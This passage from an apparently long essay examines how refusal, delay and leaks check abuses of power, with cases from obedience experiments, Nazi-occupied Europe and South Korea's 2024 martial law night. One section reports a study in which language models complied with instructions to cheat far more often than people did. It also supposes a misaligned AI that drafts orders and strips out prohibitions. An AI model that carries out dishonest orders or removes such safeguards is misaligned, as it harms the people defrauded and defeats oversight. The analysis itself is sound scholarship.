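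This supports treating leakage as a separate protection. A ruler who dismissed everyone who refused would have removed only five of the 14 people who reported. Even when everyone carries out an order, a warning can still reach someone able to stop it, if the people carrying it out have somewhere safe to send one.

Every participant had an anonymous mailbox, so its effect on reporting is unknown. Suppose that without it, the nine compliers who reported would have kept quiet and the five refusers who reported would still have done so. With ten independent witnesses who behaved like these students, the probability of at least one report would be 0.63 with the mailbox and 0.29 without it. With 60 witnesses, it would be above 0.99 with the mailbox and 0.87 without it. These estimates are rough, because 14 reports among 149 people are compatible with a true rate between about 6 and 15 per cent,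 and officials in one ministry are far from independent.

The researchers found no significant differences between the three groups in six dimensions of personality, or in how much participants cared about other people's gains. With so few reporters, they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result does not support the idea that a planner could easily use a questionnaire to screen out future whistleblowers, or a ministry to recruit them.

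### Seven minutes and several months

The ranking of these responses probably generalizes better than the percentages. When people could obey, refuse or report, obeying was most common and reporting least common. There is reason to expect reporting to be rarer than refusal elsewhere too, because a person who refuses can walk away, whereas one who reports has to expect further dealings with both the authority and the institution. Supervision plausibly has the same effect outside the laboratory, since an official who works alone can more easily pretend to comply.

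The percentages from these experiments could be too high or too low for people working for a state. Milgram pointed out that his experimenter could not dock anyone's pay or send anyone to jail, and he expected a general to command much more obedience. Soldiers and police who refuse orders in the field may face punishments that no university would allow. But officials know the law better than volunteers know the rules of psychology experiments, and they can call a lawyer or a union before acting.

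The Amsterdam session's short duration is a more serious limitation for a model that counts witness-days. The session lasted about 40 minutes and offered one opportunity to post a form, so it measured the chance that a person reports an order soon after receiving it, not the chance that he reports it on any given day. The timeline model's rate of 0.001 a day could be far too low for the first day and far too high for the hundredth. The experiment therefore cannot show whether slowing an operation down produces more reports.

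### Dishonest instructions for people and language models

Under partial automation, software may replace the official who receives the order. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, responded to the same instructions.

They began with a game in which a person sees ten die rolls and reports the results, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. They asked 390 people to write instructions telling an agent how to report the rolls. They then gave these instructions to language models and to another 975 people, who had a financial incentive to follow them. When told to cheat fully by reporting a six every time, people did so in about 40 per cent of cases. Without any added warning, Llama 3.3 did so in 79 per cent,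 and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98 per cent.

Differences in wording did not explain this. People often refused even when given instructions written for a machine, and the models still complied when given instructions written for people.

A second game was closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. Declaring nothing counted as full cheating.

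| Response to an instruction to declare nothing | Human agents | Language model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

People and models were equally likely to be completely honest here, but people more often carried out only part of the dishonest order (the middle row), like the participants who gave Milgram's learner a weaker shock than the experimenter wanted. If that pattern held in government, replacing officials with such models would remove much of the half-hearted compliance, even where outright refusal stayed at the same level. The die-roll game is less reassuring about refusal, because the models' compliance there was nearly total.

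The people who gave the instructions were also less honest when they could be vague. In two earlier experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95 per cent reported the rolls honestly when they did it themselves. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll. When they could set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A vague goal lets the person in charge avoid stating the improper part, which also leaves a human subordinate with less to object to. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. That evidence helps only if someone other than the order-giver can read it.

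### Warnings that the order-giver could remove

Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse. They wrote a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system instructions, which an operator sets for all of a model's work, or at the end of the user's request.

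The prohibition at the end of the request worked best in both games. In the die-roll game, GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations, but the other three models still usually cheated unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. In the tax game, the warnings at the end of the request worked well for every model except Llama, while the specific reminder in the system instructions had no clear effect.

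This result is awkward for a government because someone has to foresee the particular kind of wrongdoing and attach a ban to each request, which is far harder than writing one general rule. The ban also sits next to the order, so a misaligned AI that drafts the orders and controls how they reach the other software can leave the ban out. A separate system that adds the ban automatically would be safer, as long as the AI cannot change that system.

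A model's refusal may also be less durable than an official's. The head of the legal department remembers rejecting an order, and her colleagues may hear about it. A model with no memory of earlier requests can receive the same order in new words a minute later. Unless the system keeps an independent record of refusals, only the person making the request learns of them.

The experiments cover models from 2023 and 2024, and all three developers have since released several newer generations. The compliance figures are therefore not reliable estimates for the AI agents of October 2026, which may refuse more or less often. More capable models do not necessarily refuse more. Of the four models tested, the three newer ones were harder to restrain than GPT-4. Köbis and colleagues suggested that developers might have trained the newer models more strongly to please users, but could not establish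 the cause.

Compliance rates also don't measure whether an AI agent would report wrongdoing without being asked. Köbis and colleagues measured what agents declared, not whether they warned anyone. A test of reporting has to let an agent come across misconduct during an ordinary task, give it a working channel such as email, and leave reporting out of its instructions. It also has to count false accusations, because a court that receives many of them will take longer to believe a true one. The recipient matters too, because an agent that sends its concerns only to the office that issued the order has refused or complained without alerting anyone else.

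## Occupied Europe, 1940–1945: open refusal, poor records and warnings compared

Between 1940 and 1945, German authorities across much of Europe shared the aim of finding, deporting and killing the Jews of each occupied country. They worked through administrations that differed widely in their records, police and degree of German supervision. Historians can therefore compare refusal, bad records and leaks in cases where lives depended on them, which no laboratory study of obedience could do.

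The sharpest contrast is between three neighbouring countries. The population figures below come from *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006), and the death rates come from *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a study of how governments have misused population data.

| Country | Jews under occupation | Share killed | Number killed, calculated from the share |
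|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 73% | 102,000 |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 40% | 26,000 |
| France | 320,000 | 25% | 80,000 |

If the same share of Jews had been killed in the Netherlands as in Belgium, about 46,000 more would have survived. Antisemitism was comparatively weak in the Netherlands before the war, so stronger local antisemitism does not explain the higher Dutch death rate.

### Jacob Lentz's register and identity card

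Many historians have looked for an explanation in the Dutch civil service, above all in its records. The Netherlands had built a national population register in peacetime. H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics office, reported in 1938 that the register would follow each person "from cradle to grave", and expected it to simplify municipal administration and help social research. By early 1941 his successor at the population registration office, Jacob Lentz, had adapted the register to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti.

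Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the head of the German occupation government, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register by late February 1941. As far as anyone knows, hardly anybody refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Germans classed 140,001 as Jews. Municipal clerks copied the answers onto their own register cards and sent the forms to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague. His staff used the forms to make two copies of a central card index, and one copy went to the German agency that selected people for Westerbork, the transit camp. Trains to the death camps began leaving Westerbork in mid-July 1942.

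Lentz also designed an identity card, compulsory from April 1941 for everyone aged 15 or over. Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* describes its photograph, fingerprint and unique number. Officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews. Three watermarks made the card hard to forge, according to Kenyon College, which holds an example. Police could use the register to find a family at home, and the card made it dangerous for anyone who had left home to use another name.

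According to Croes's summary, the historian Hans Blom considered the nearly complete register and the hard-to-forge identity card the most important features of a very efficient bureaucracy. Blom argued that Belgium and France had worse registers because their people had a tradition of evading the government. If he is right, poor records protected people in those countries without any official deciding to resist.

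Even the Dutch system had delays, but they protected nobody. Lentz's office needed several months to finish the card index, even with 25 typists lent by the Jewish Council, which the Germans used to administer the Jewish population. The 80,000 cards for Amsterdam were the main reason. The Sicherheitspolizei, the German security police, did not want to wait and told municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists. Since the towns held the same information as Lentz's office, its backlog hardly hindered the police.

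### Why survival varied under a single register

Croes and Peter Tammes tested the importance of the register by comparing Dutch towns. They matched wartime lists of Jewish residents from 306 municipalities against a memorial book of the dead, and counted anyone missing from the book as a survivor. A victim with a wrong date of birth could therefore be counted as a survivor, and their average survival rate of 29.6 per cent is slightly above the accepted 27.1.

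The differences between places are far too large to be clerical mistakes. The survival rate of Jewish residents was 20 per cent in the province of Drenthe and 51 per cent in the province of Utrecht. It was 24 per cent in Rotterdam and 52 per cent in the eastern city of Enschede. More recent work points to even wider differences. Researchers quoted by NL Times found that only 111 of 1,142 Jewish residents survived in five municipalities in the province of Groningen.

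Clerks registered Jews in the same way everywhere, but survival varied widely from place to place. Croes rightly concludes that registration did not doom them, but he goes too far when he says the variation rules out registration as an explanation of the low national survival rate. A good register could have made survival less likely in every town while other causes made some towns much worse than others. Croes's own figures are consistent with this. Survival was below the Belgian average of 60 per cent in all 11 provinces, and outside Amsterdam, where most Dutch Jews lived, it works out at only about 36 per cent.

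A nationwide factor probably made the Netherlands more dangerous, but the register is only one candidate. The country had a German civilian administration in which the SS and the Nazi Party were strong, whereas Belgium and France had military administrations that were less willing to take part in the persecution. It was also densely populated, had few forests to hide in and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Like the register, these conditions applied to the whole country, so comparing Dutch towns cannot separate their effects from the register's.

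That comparison is more useful for studying the police. In the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish residents, fewer people survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German. Whether the mayor was pro-German made no significant difference. The views of the police, who carried out the arrests, seem to have mattered more than the mayor's.

Croes also believes historians have underestimated the hunt for people in hiding. By his count, at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands, and the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them, or about 43 per cent. In Belgium they caught at most 8,240 of roughly 30,000, or 27 per cent. A group of 54 Dutch Nazis, the Kolonne Henneicke, worked for a bounty and seized about 8,370 Jews in Amsterdam, some of them in hiding. In the province of Utrecht, the Germans left most of the hunt to a branch of the city's detective force and supervised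 it loosely. The detectives started late and let many people go, sometimes for money. Corruption and lax supervision saved lives there, even though the police had the same register as in Amsterdam.

Another common explanation is that the Dutch were unusually obedient to authority. To test it, Croes and Tammes measured how closely local Christians followed their churches' instructions on which party to vote for. More Jews survived where people were more obedient by this measure. But obedience to a church is a poor measure of obedience to an occupier, and some churches may have encouraged their members to help. The result weakens confident claims about Dutch obedience but offers little alternative explanation.

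### Delay that did not help

The Dutch study found that Jews were less likely to survive in towns where deportations started later, contrary to the expectation that delay protects people. Croes has no firm explanation for this.

An early shock may have worked as a warning. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller argue that the Germans put so much pressure on Jews in Belgium from the start that large numbers rushed into hiding by September and October 1942. In the Netherlands the authorities relied more on deception and handed out temporary exemptions from deportation. These gave people a reason to wait, and most soon lapsed. The exemptions did delay deportation, but that delay may have kept people at the addresses on their registration cards.

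Croes doubts that exemptions explain much. About 28,800 of the 41,600 in force in November 1942 belonged to Jews in Amsterdam, so they can hardly account for low survival elsewhere. From September 1942, about half of the Jews in Amsterdam whom the Germans summoned for transport failed to appear, although they risked being sent to the Mauthausen concentration camp. Many Dutch Jews therefore understood the danger and acted on it, but they then had to stay hidden for more than two years while the police searched for them.

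The Germans could stop a small deception once they discovered it, as they did at Westerbork. Some people arrived there with papers that marked them for punishment, usually because police had caught them in hiding. Jewish clerks in the camp administration warned them, and they got rid of the papers before registration. In April 1943 the Sicherheitspolizei stopped relying on the marks and sent separate lists of names.

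Seltzer and Anderson offer more direct evidence that the register mattered. They write that refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and that avoiding registration best explains the difference. Croes, however, finds that German and Dutch Jews survived at the same rate nationwide. His figures come from registration lists, so they leave out people who never registered. But if, as he reports, hardly anyone stayed off the lists, unregistered people were too few to explain a difference between whole nationalities.

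### René Carmille's punched cards

France had no register as good as the Dutch one, but René Carmille, a senior army official, was building one. He ran the statistical service of the Vichy government, the French regime that collaborated with Germany. He gave people 13-digit identification numbers and planned to keep a file on every citizen, using punched cards that machines could sort.

Whether Carmille endangered French Jews or protected them is still in dispute. Seltzer and Anderson place him among the heads of statistical agencies who used the occupation to propose large new data collections, exposing vulnerable people to further risk. La Jaune et la Rouge (2020), the alumni magazine of his old engineering school, defends him as a saboteur. By its account, his offices in Clermont-Ferrand and Limoges had to process about 110,000 forms from Vichy's commission for Jewish affairs. He delayed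 the work through oral instructions, and after three years his staff had produced only anonymous totals, which were still unfinished when the Gestapo arrested him in February 1944. He died in Dachau. Broche (2020), in *Le contrôleur général Carmille, la statistique au service de la Résistance*, also presents him as a resister who protected many people.

If the defence is accurate, this was slow-walking, which is hard to tell from ordinary delay. Oral instructions leave no written record, which would have protected Carmille at the time and gives historians little to check. His service was also late with work that it wanted to finish. Checks on applications for a new identity card should have taken less than 20 days but took months, largely because conscientious clerks kept finding and correcting wrong answers on the forms. One regional office gave the wife of Marshal Pétain, the head of the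 regime, two different numbers. The arrest does not settle whether the delay was deliberate either, because Carmille was also using his files to prepare a secret mobilisation against the Germans.

Both accounts may be partly true, since he could have built a dangerous system and still obstructed one use of it. A slow punched-card office would have protected French Jews only if their persecutors had no other way to find them. In the Netherlands, the Sicherheitspolizei got around a slow card index by demanding lists from the towns. The high French survival rate doesn't show how many people he saved, because Vichy also resisted the persecution of native-born French Jews while it helped persecute immigrant Jews, and France had thinly populated regions where people could hide.

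### Three days' warning in Copenhagen

In Denmark, a leak played the central part. The government resigned on 28 August 1943 after strikes and sabotage, and the German military commander took control the following night, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Danes Help Jews Escape to Neutral Sweden*. A month later, the Germans were ready to arrest the country's roughly 7,500 Jews.

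On 28 September, Georg Duckwitz, the maritime attaché at the German embassy in Copenhagen, told Hans Hedtoft, a leading Danish politician, what the Germans were planning and when. According to Jewish Virtual Library, Hedtoft remembered him as "white with indignation and shame". On the same day, two officials from Adolf Eichmann's department were at the transport ministry in Berlin to arrange the deportation trains. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial authority, records that they travelled to Copenhagen on the 29th.

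On 29 September the Swedish envoy in Copenhagen telegraphed his government that the Germans were about to arrest 6,000 Jews and take them away by ship. He also warned leaders of the Jewish community, according to *Diplomats Who Aided Jews and Other Refugees in Denmark*.

The raid came on the night of 1 October, about three days after Duckwitz had spoken to Hedtoft. Werner Best, the senior German representative in Denmark, had estimated that the first ship would carry 5,000 Jews. According to Harder's *A naval history footnote to the deportation of the Danish Jews*, the ship left Copenhagen the next morning with 198 Jews and 150 communists.

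Three days was long enough for people to leave their homes but far too short for the whole community to cross the sea, so most families first had to hide with friends, in churches or near the coast. On 2 October the Swedish press announced that Sweden would accept the refugees. Over about three weeks, fishermen took some 7,200 Jews and nearly 700 non-Jewish relatives to Sweden. Donors or the refugees usually paid for the crossing, according to the Jewish Foundation for the Righteous. The Germans deported 472 people by Harder's count, although many accounts round this up to 500. About 98 per cent of Denmark's Jews survived the war.

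The crossing was dangerous even after the warning. JTA's news agency dispatch *Fishermen Establish Regular Ferry Service for Refugees Between Denmark and Sweden* (11 October 1943) reported that 800 Danish Jews had landed in Sweden the previous Friday, but that four refugee boats had sunk and German vessels were still patrolling. An informer in the fishing town of Gilleleje betrayed a group in hiding on 6 October, and the Germans deported 50 of them. Bak's *From rescue to escape in 1943* describes how two Gestapo agents acting on a tip reached the harbour at Taarbæk, north of Copenhagen, just as a boat was leaving and arrested 13 people. Leaks could therefore help the Germans too, and they became more likely as harbours filled with people.

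The leak saved so many people because it came days before the raid and Sweden, a safe country, was a short boat trip away. If Duckwitz had waited until the evening of 1 October, very few families could have left home in time. If Sweden had turned the boats away, the families he warned would have been in much the same position as the Jews of Amsterdam, hiding in an occupied country until the war ended.

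It also mattered that some Germans may not have minded the Jews' escape. Harder thinks Duckwitz probably acted together with Best, who wanted to limit the deportations and the damage to relations with the Danish authorities. Some historians, including Gunnar Paulsson, go further and suggest that the SS leadership was content to rid Denmark of its Jews by driving them to Sweden. The arrests and patrols show that not all Germans were content to let them leave. But if the man in charge of the operation partly wanted it to fail, a similar leak against a more determined opponent would probably save fewer people.

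Duckwitz did not openly refuse anything. He kept his post, and after the war he returned to Copenhagen as West German ambassador. His case fits whistleblowing better than gossip because he understood the plan and, unless Best was protecting him, took a serious risk to disclose it.

### The offer at Józefów

In Reserve Police Battalion 101, some men openly refused to kill, but the killing went on. Most of the battalion's members were middle-aged family men from Hamburg. According to LitCharts' guide to *Ordinary Men*, the historian Christopher Browning's book on the battalion, they drove to Józefów, a Polish town with about 1,800 Jewish inhabitants, on 13 July 1942. They had orders to send men of working age to labour camps and to shoot the women, children, old and sick on the spot.

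The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained this with tears in his eyes. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to take part. One man stepped forward at once and others followed, about a dozen in all. Trapp had told the men that orders were orders, but nobody recalled seeing him at the shooting site, and some of them resented his absence.

More men dropped out during the day. LitCharts' *Initiation to Mass Murder* describes how some asked to leave once they saw where they would have to shoot, or after they had killed someone. One officer at first refused such requests, while a sergeant in another company readily granted them. Others hid or looked busy elsewhere instead of asking. Browning writes, in a passage reprinted by Facing History (2023), that most of the policemen also avoided shooting children despite their orders. Still, when another sergeant offered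 to excuse men before their first round of shooting, nobody accepted.

When men could not continue, Trapp sent them to their barracks, and the rest did the shooting. They were easy to replace even though manpower was short. Browning (1991) reports in *One Day in Jozefow* that the regime set aside almost no military resources for clearing the ghettos, and that the SS commander in charge had received the task without the men to carry it out. The battalion later took part in further massacres.

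Individual refusal is much less likely to stop the operation here than in a chain of signatures, where one person can hold it up. Suppose a commander needs any 100 of his 400 men. Even if each man refuses independently with probability 0.7, about 120 remain on average, and the chance that he has enough is about 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why individual refusal rarely stops work that many people can do. The men would have to refuse collectively, and Trapp may have made that less likely by excusing them one at a time.

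Browning concludes in *Ordinary Men* that careerism and pressure from comrades moved the men more than deference to authority or fear of punishment. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and argued instead that the men shared a murderous antisemitism that was widespread in Germany, and killed because they believed it was right. If Goldhagen is right, few men refused because few objected, and Józefów is poor evidence of how people respond to an order they think is wrong.

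The hiding, the requests to stop and the reluctance to shoot children fit Browning's account better. But much of the evidence comes from murder investigations in Hamburg in the 1960s, which gave the former policemen strong reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Either way, a man could step out that morning without severe punishment, but most did not.

As far as the record shows, the men who stepped out also warned nobody who could have helped. They went back to barracks. Unlike Denmark's Jews, the Jews of Józefów did not have three days to escape or a nearby refuge like Sweden. Prosecutors in Hamburg took up the case about 20 years later.

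### Causes that came together

The difference in survival between Denmark and the Netherlands doesn't show how much Duckwitz's leak helped, because conditions in the two countries were so different. The Danish escape began 14 months after the trains started leaving Westerbork. By then Germany had lost at Stalingrad, and more people in occupied countries expected it to lose the war. The Netherlands had about 19 times as many Jewish residents as Denmark, and Denmark's own government had stayed in office for most of the occupation. A Danish fisherman who helped in 1943 could be home by the next day, while a Dutch family that took someone in during the summer of 1942 had to keep the secret for almost three years.

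The gap of 33 percentage points between the Netherlands and Belgium is just as hard to explain, because there are too few countries and too many causes to work out how much each cause contributed. The Netherlands had the better register, the more committed German administration, the more successful hunt for people in hiding and fewer escape routes. Survival also varied widely within Belgium. Croes cites rates of 65 per cent in Liège and 63 per cent in Brussels, but only 35 per cent in Antwerp, which is close to the Dutch rate outside Amsterdam.

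Croes recommends extending his town-by-town method to other countries. Historians could then compare Dutch and Belgian towns that had similar policing but different registers. This would test the effect of the records much better than another comparison of national averages.

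## South Korea's martial law night of December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so his opponents needed 151 votes. About two and a half hours later, all 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in six hours after his declaration.

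The night in Seoul is only one case, but radio traffic, testimony and court rulings show when many of its steps happened. We can therefore estimate how long each kind of obstacle delayed the soldiers, which we can't do from the comparison of occupied countries.

### From the broadcast to the vote

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) puts the declaration at 22:27 and the landing of the first helicopters at the Assembly at 23:40. *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026), written for the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, reconstructs the flights from a transcript of the crews' radio messages. Together, the accounts cover the 167 minutes from the declaration until a second group of soldiers landed.

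| Time | Minutes | What happened | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:27–22:55 | 28 | The crews had not yet begun to prepare for take-off | Error or delay |
| 22:55–22:59 | 4 | Soldiers boarded and the crews got ready | None |
| 22:59–23:11 | 12 | The helicopters circled, waiting for clearance to enter Seoul | Refusal |
| 23:11–23:40 | 29 | They flew to the Assembly and landed | Delay |
| 23:40–00:16 | 36 | They unloaded and took off again | Unexplained |
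| 00:16–00:43 | 27 | They flew to the Special Warfare Command in Icheon, outside Seoul | Delay |
| 00:43–00:54 | 11 | More soldiers were slow to board | Delay or slow-walking |
| 00:54–01:14 | 20 | They flew back and landed | Delay |

The Assembly took up the resolution at 01:00 and passed it about two minutes later, so the second group arrived 12 minutes too late. The helicopter that carried it took off again after just over three minutes.

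The helicopters needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace, and he refused it. According to Won, Kim turned them down three times, first at 22:46, because they did not explain clearly why they wanted to fly in. Won says this delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, and The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* says more than 40, but the radio transcript shows a wait of only 12.

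Twelve minutes is probably too low. By the transcript's times, the crews had only four minutes to load, take off and reach the edge of the restricted airspace, and the helicopters then took 29 minutes to get from there to the Assembly. Yet they later flew all the way from Icheon in 20. Either clearance came after 23:11 or something else delayed them.

But 40 minutes looks too high if the crews started preparing at 22:55. If they had left then and flown as fast as they later did from Icheon, they would have landed at 23:15, which is 25 minutes earlier than they did. The colonel's refusals therefore probably delayed them by between 12 and 25 minutes, unless his first refusal, at 22:46, was the reason they were still on the ground at 22:55.

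The colonel refused because he was not given a clear purpose for the flight. This was a procedural objection, and he did not have to decide that martial law was unlawful to make it. A better-prepared planner might have satisfied him with a plausible story. Still, it took courage to refuse three times, minutes after the president had declared martial law, when the soldiers said they were on an emergency mission.

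Six days later, The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jong-dae* gave a different explanation for the late arrival. Kim, a former lawmaker and military expert, said special forces members had told him they were on standby from shortly before seven that evening. Nobody had explained why, so they assumed it was an exercise. Because the army cancels exercises in bad weather, the aviation unit neglected its preparations when snow began to fall. By his account, the first soldiers arrived at 23:48, 48 minutes after the time in their orders.

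Kim's story is second-hand, but it fits the 28 minutes that passed before the crews began to prepare. It is also compatible with the colonel's refusals, because a flight that starts late can also be delayed on the way. If the story is true, the organisers' secrecy worked against them, because the crews would probably not have made their mistake had they known what the flight was for.

In Icheon, a pilot asked why the soldiers weren't boarding, and a crew member answered that they had not even approached the helicopter. The battalion commander then wanted someone to ask ground control about it. The soldiers may have been disorganised or delaying on purpose. The wait alone made little difference, because without it the helicopter would still have landed at 01:03, a minute after the vote. Without both the wait and 12 minutes of refusal, it would have landed at 00:51, 11 minutes before the vote.

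### Orders that officers did not carry out

In its ruling on Yoon's impeachment, the Constitutional Court found that soldiers broke windows to enter the Assembly's main building. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an unofficial English translation of the ruling as the court read it out, includes Yoon's order to the Army Special Warfare Command and others. Since there was not yet a quorum, he told them to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside", but they didn't drag anyone out.

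Won describes how two officers handled such orders. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring the lawmakers out, but he told his troops to wait at the Seogang Bridge for further instructions instead of crossing to the island where the Assembly stands. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki was ordered to drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd, but did very little. Cho's order was closer to slow-walking than to open refusal, because a superior would have trouble telling troops waiting at a bridge from troops delayed by traffic.

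Military lawyers objected openly. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered his troops to seize the servers of the National Election Commission, his legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, told him that this would violate the constitution, and the six other members of her office also objected. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the legal director of the army's 1st Corps, reported that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal. Her corps sent no troops, although others did. President Yoon telephoned Hong Jang-won, the deputy chief of the intelligence service, and ordered him to help with arrests, but Hong did not carry out the order.

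Not all the restraint was disobedience. The Diplomat credits the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade with keeping live ammunition away from his men, but the criminal court that later convicted Yoon counted Yoon's own ban on live ammunition in his favour. The Diplomat also cites a retired general who said field commanders received only broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly", with no rules on the use of force. Officers therefore had to decide for themselves what to do with the people inside. Some may have done little because they thought the operation was wrong, and others because nobody had told them exactly what to do.

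### The raid on the election commission

Yoon had also ordered an inspection of the election commission's computers, citing unproven claims of fraud. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* cites Lee Gi-heon, an opposition lawmaker, on counterintelligence troops' response to the order. Lee said a senior officer had assembled more than 100 investigators. When a Major Choi said he could not believe the orders, the officer allegedly beat him, forced him onto a bus and told him to secure the servers.

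The troops then wasted time near the commission, for instance by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, until the Assembly had voted and they could leave. Another officer turned back at a motorway rest stop. Lee credits this passive resistance with preventing the removal of any servers.

If the account is accurate, the major suffered for objecting openly, while the men who ate noodles used up time without a confrontation. Stalling worked only because the vote was about to end the operation. If the vote had failed, they would eventually have had to go in or refuse.

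Other soldiers did reach the commission. According to the Constitutional Court, they restricted access to its headquarters, took the mobile phones of the staff on duty and recorded its computer systems. GIGA (2025), a study by a German research institute, reports that martial law forces secured the commission's buildings. This part of the operation therefore largely took control, although the servers stayed in place. No lawmakers were rushing there to vote, and no large crowd stood in the way.

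### The police cordon

The police helped Yoon more than the stories of resistance suggest. Hours before the declaration, he summoned the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, and the chief of the Seoul police to a safe house, where they discussed the plan with the defence minister. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), the two chiefs later deployed about 300 officers around the Assembly's entrances. When lawmakers and civilians protested, the police briefly let lawmakers and staff through, then sealed the grounds for more than two hours.

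Yoon called Cho six times that night. Some lawmakers climbed the fences, including Lee Jae-myung, then the opposition leader and now president. Others never got in. The resolution passed with 190 votes and would have failed if the police had kept out another 40 lawmakers.

On 18 December 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Cho from office for this. He had argued that he sent the officers to keep order and prevent clashes, but the court did not believe him. Yet Won lists Cho among the people who resisted, because he did not carry out orders to arrest lawmakers and to track down a list of politicians, journalists and judges. Like some of Milgram's participants, Cho obeyed some of his orders and ignored the rest, and the ones he obeyed nearly prevented the vote.

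The Constitutional Court nevertheless gave the police some of the credit when it removed Yoon on 4 April 2025. It said that the quick vote had been possible only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police". Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, notes that the court questioned 16 witnesses, including Cho and the former defence minister, and set out the facts in detail over 114 pages. The finding is therefore well informed, but the court had to decide whether Yoon had broken the law, which did not require working out how much each group had contributed to stopping him.

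GIGA gives more weight to the public, arguing that the attempt failed only because opposition parties and civil society mobilised quickly, and that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed unlawful orders. Lee livestreamed himself on his way to the Assembly and called on people to defend it, and civilians physically kept soldiers out of the main hall. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* likewise says that lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances. The soldiers' passivity and the crowd's resistance would each have worked less well alone. Because the soldiers did not use much force, the crowd had time to gather and could hold the doors.

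### If the helicopters had landed on time

Whether the late landing saved the vote depends on how many lawmakers were already inside. The Constitutional Court's ruling gives no minute-by-minute count, but Yoon's order to break down the doors implies that too few were inside to vote when he gave it.

For a rough estimate, suppose lawmakers arrived at a steady rate from 22:27 until all 190 were present at 01:00. This rate is invented. The table shows how many lawmakers the soldiers would have found at different landing times, and how long the soldiers would have had before the vote at 01:02.

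| First landing | Lawmakers inside | Minutes before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 23:00, as ordered | 41 | 122 |
| 23:15, the earliest without the colonel's refusals | 60 | 107 |
| 23:40, according to Won | 91 | 82 |
| 23:48, according to Kim Jong-dae | 101 | 74 |

At this rate, the 151st lawmaker would have arrived at about 00:29, so even the late soldiers would have landed well before the Assembly could vote. Lawmakers probably did not arrive so evenly, because the police let some through and then closed the gates. If most came early, the soldiers would have found more lawmakers inside at every time in the table than this rate implies.

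The soldiers who landed at 23:40 had 82 minutes to stop the vote but did not. Another 25 minutes would have changed the result only if they had used the time differently, so there is reason to doubt that the colonel alone saved the Assembly.

However, soldiers who are unwilling to drag lawmakers out of a full chamber may be willing to stand in front of an empty one. With 41 or 60 lawmakers inside and a smaller crowd outside, they could perhaps have locked the building without hurting anyone. The soldiers' early arrival would therefore have helped Yoon by giving them more time and making his orders easier to obey. GIGA, too, writes that a delay in mobilising the military gave lawmakers a chance to enter.

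Reinforcements would have mattered more as the night went on. If the refusals delayed the second group by 25 minutes, it would otherwise have landed at 00:49, before the vote. Kim Jong-dae said that another brigade had to turn back on its way, and that two more were due to reach Seoul from the south-west the next day, which would have brought the total into the thousands. If he was right, every half hour of delay helped the lawmakers, and they would have found it hard to hold another vote a day later if the one at 01:00 had failed.

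### Crude measures and disputed preparations

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It held that he had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable period. Verfassungsblog (2026), a website on constitutional law, finds the court's reasoning close to the Constitutional Court's. The district court rejected the prosecutors' claim that he had prepared for about a year because it found the measures "too crude" for that and the evidence insufficient, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial*. Financial News' *"Insurrection Ringleader" Yoon Suk Yeol Given Life at First Trial* (2026) reports that, in deciding the sentence, the judges considered that most of the plans had failed and that Yoon had tried to limit the use of force.

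Much of that night's friction may therefore have come from poor preparation. Someone who had prepared carefully for a year might have told the crews to expect a real flight, obtained clearance in advance and had the second group waiting beside the landing area. GIGA concludes that a less amateurish attempt could have succeeded, partly because the core military leaders were loyal to Yoon.

How long the plotters prepared is still disputed. GIGA refers to plans from as early as March 2024 and secret meetings of commanders throughout that year. On 12 June 2026, another panel of judges in the same district court sentenced Yoon to 30 years on charges that he had sent drones to Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law. That suggests at least some preparation before the night.

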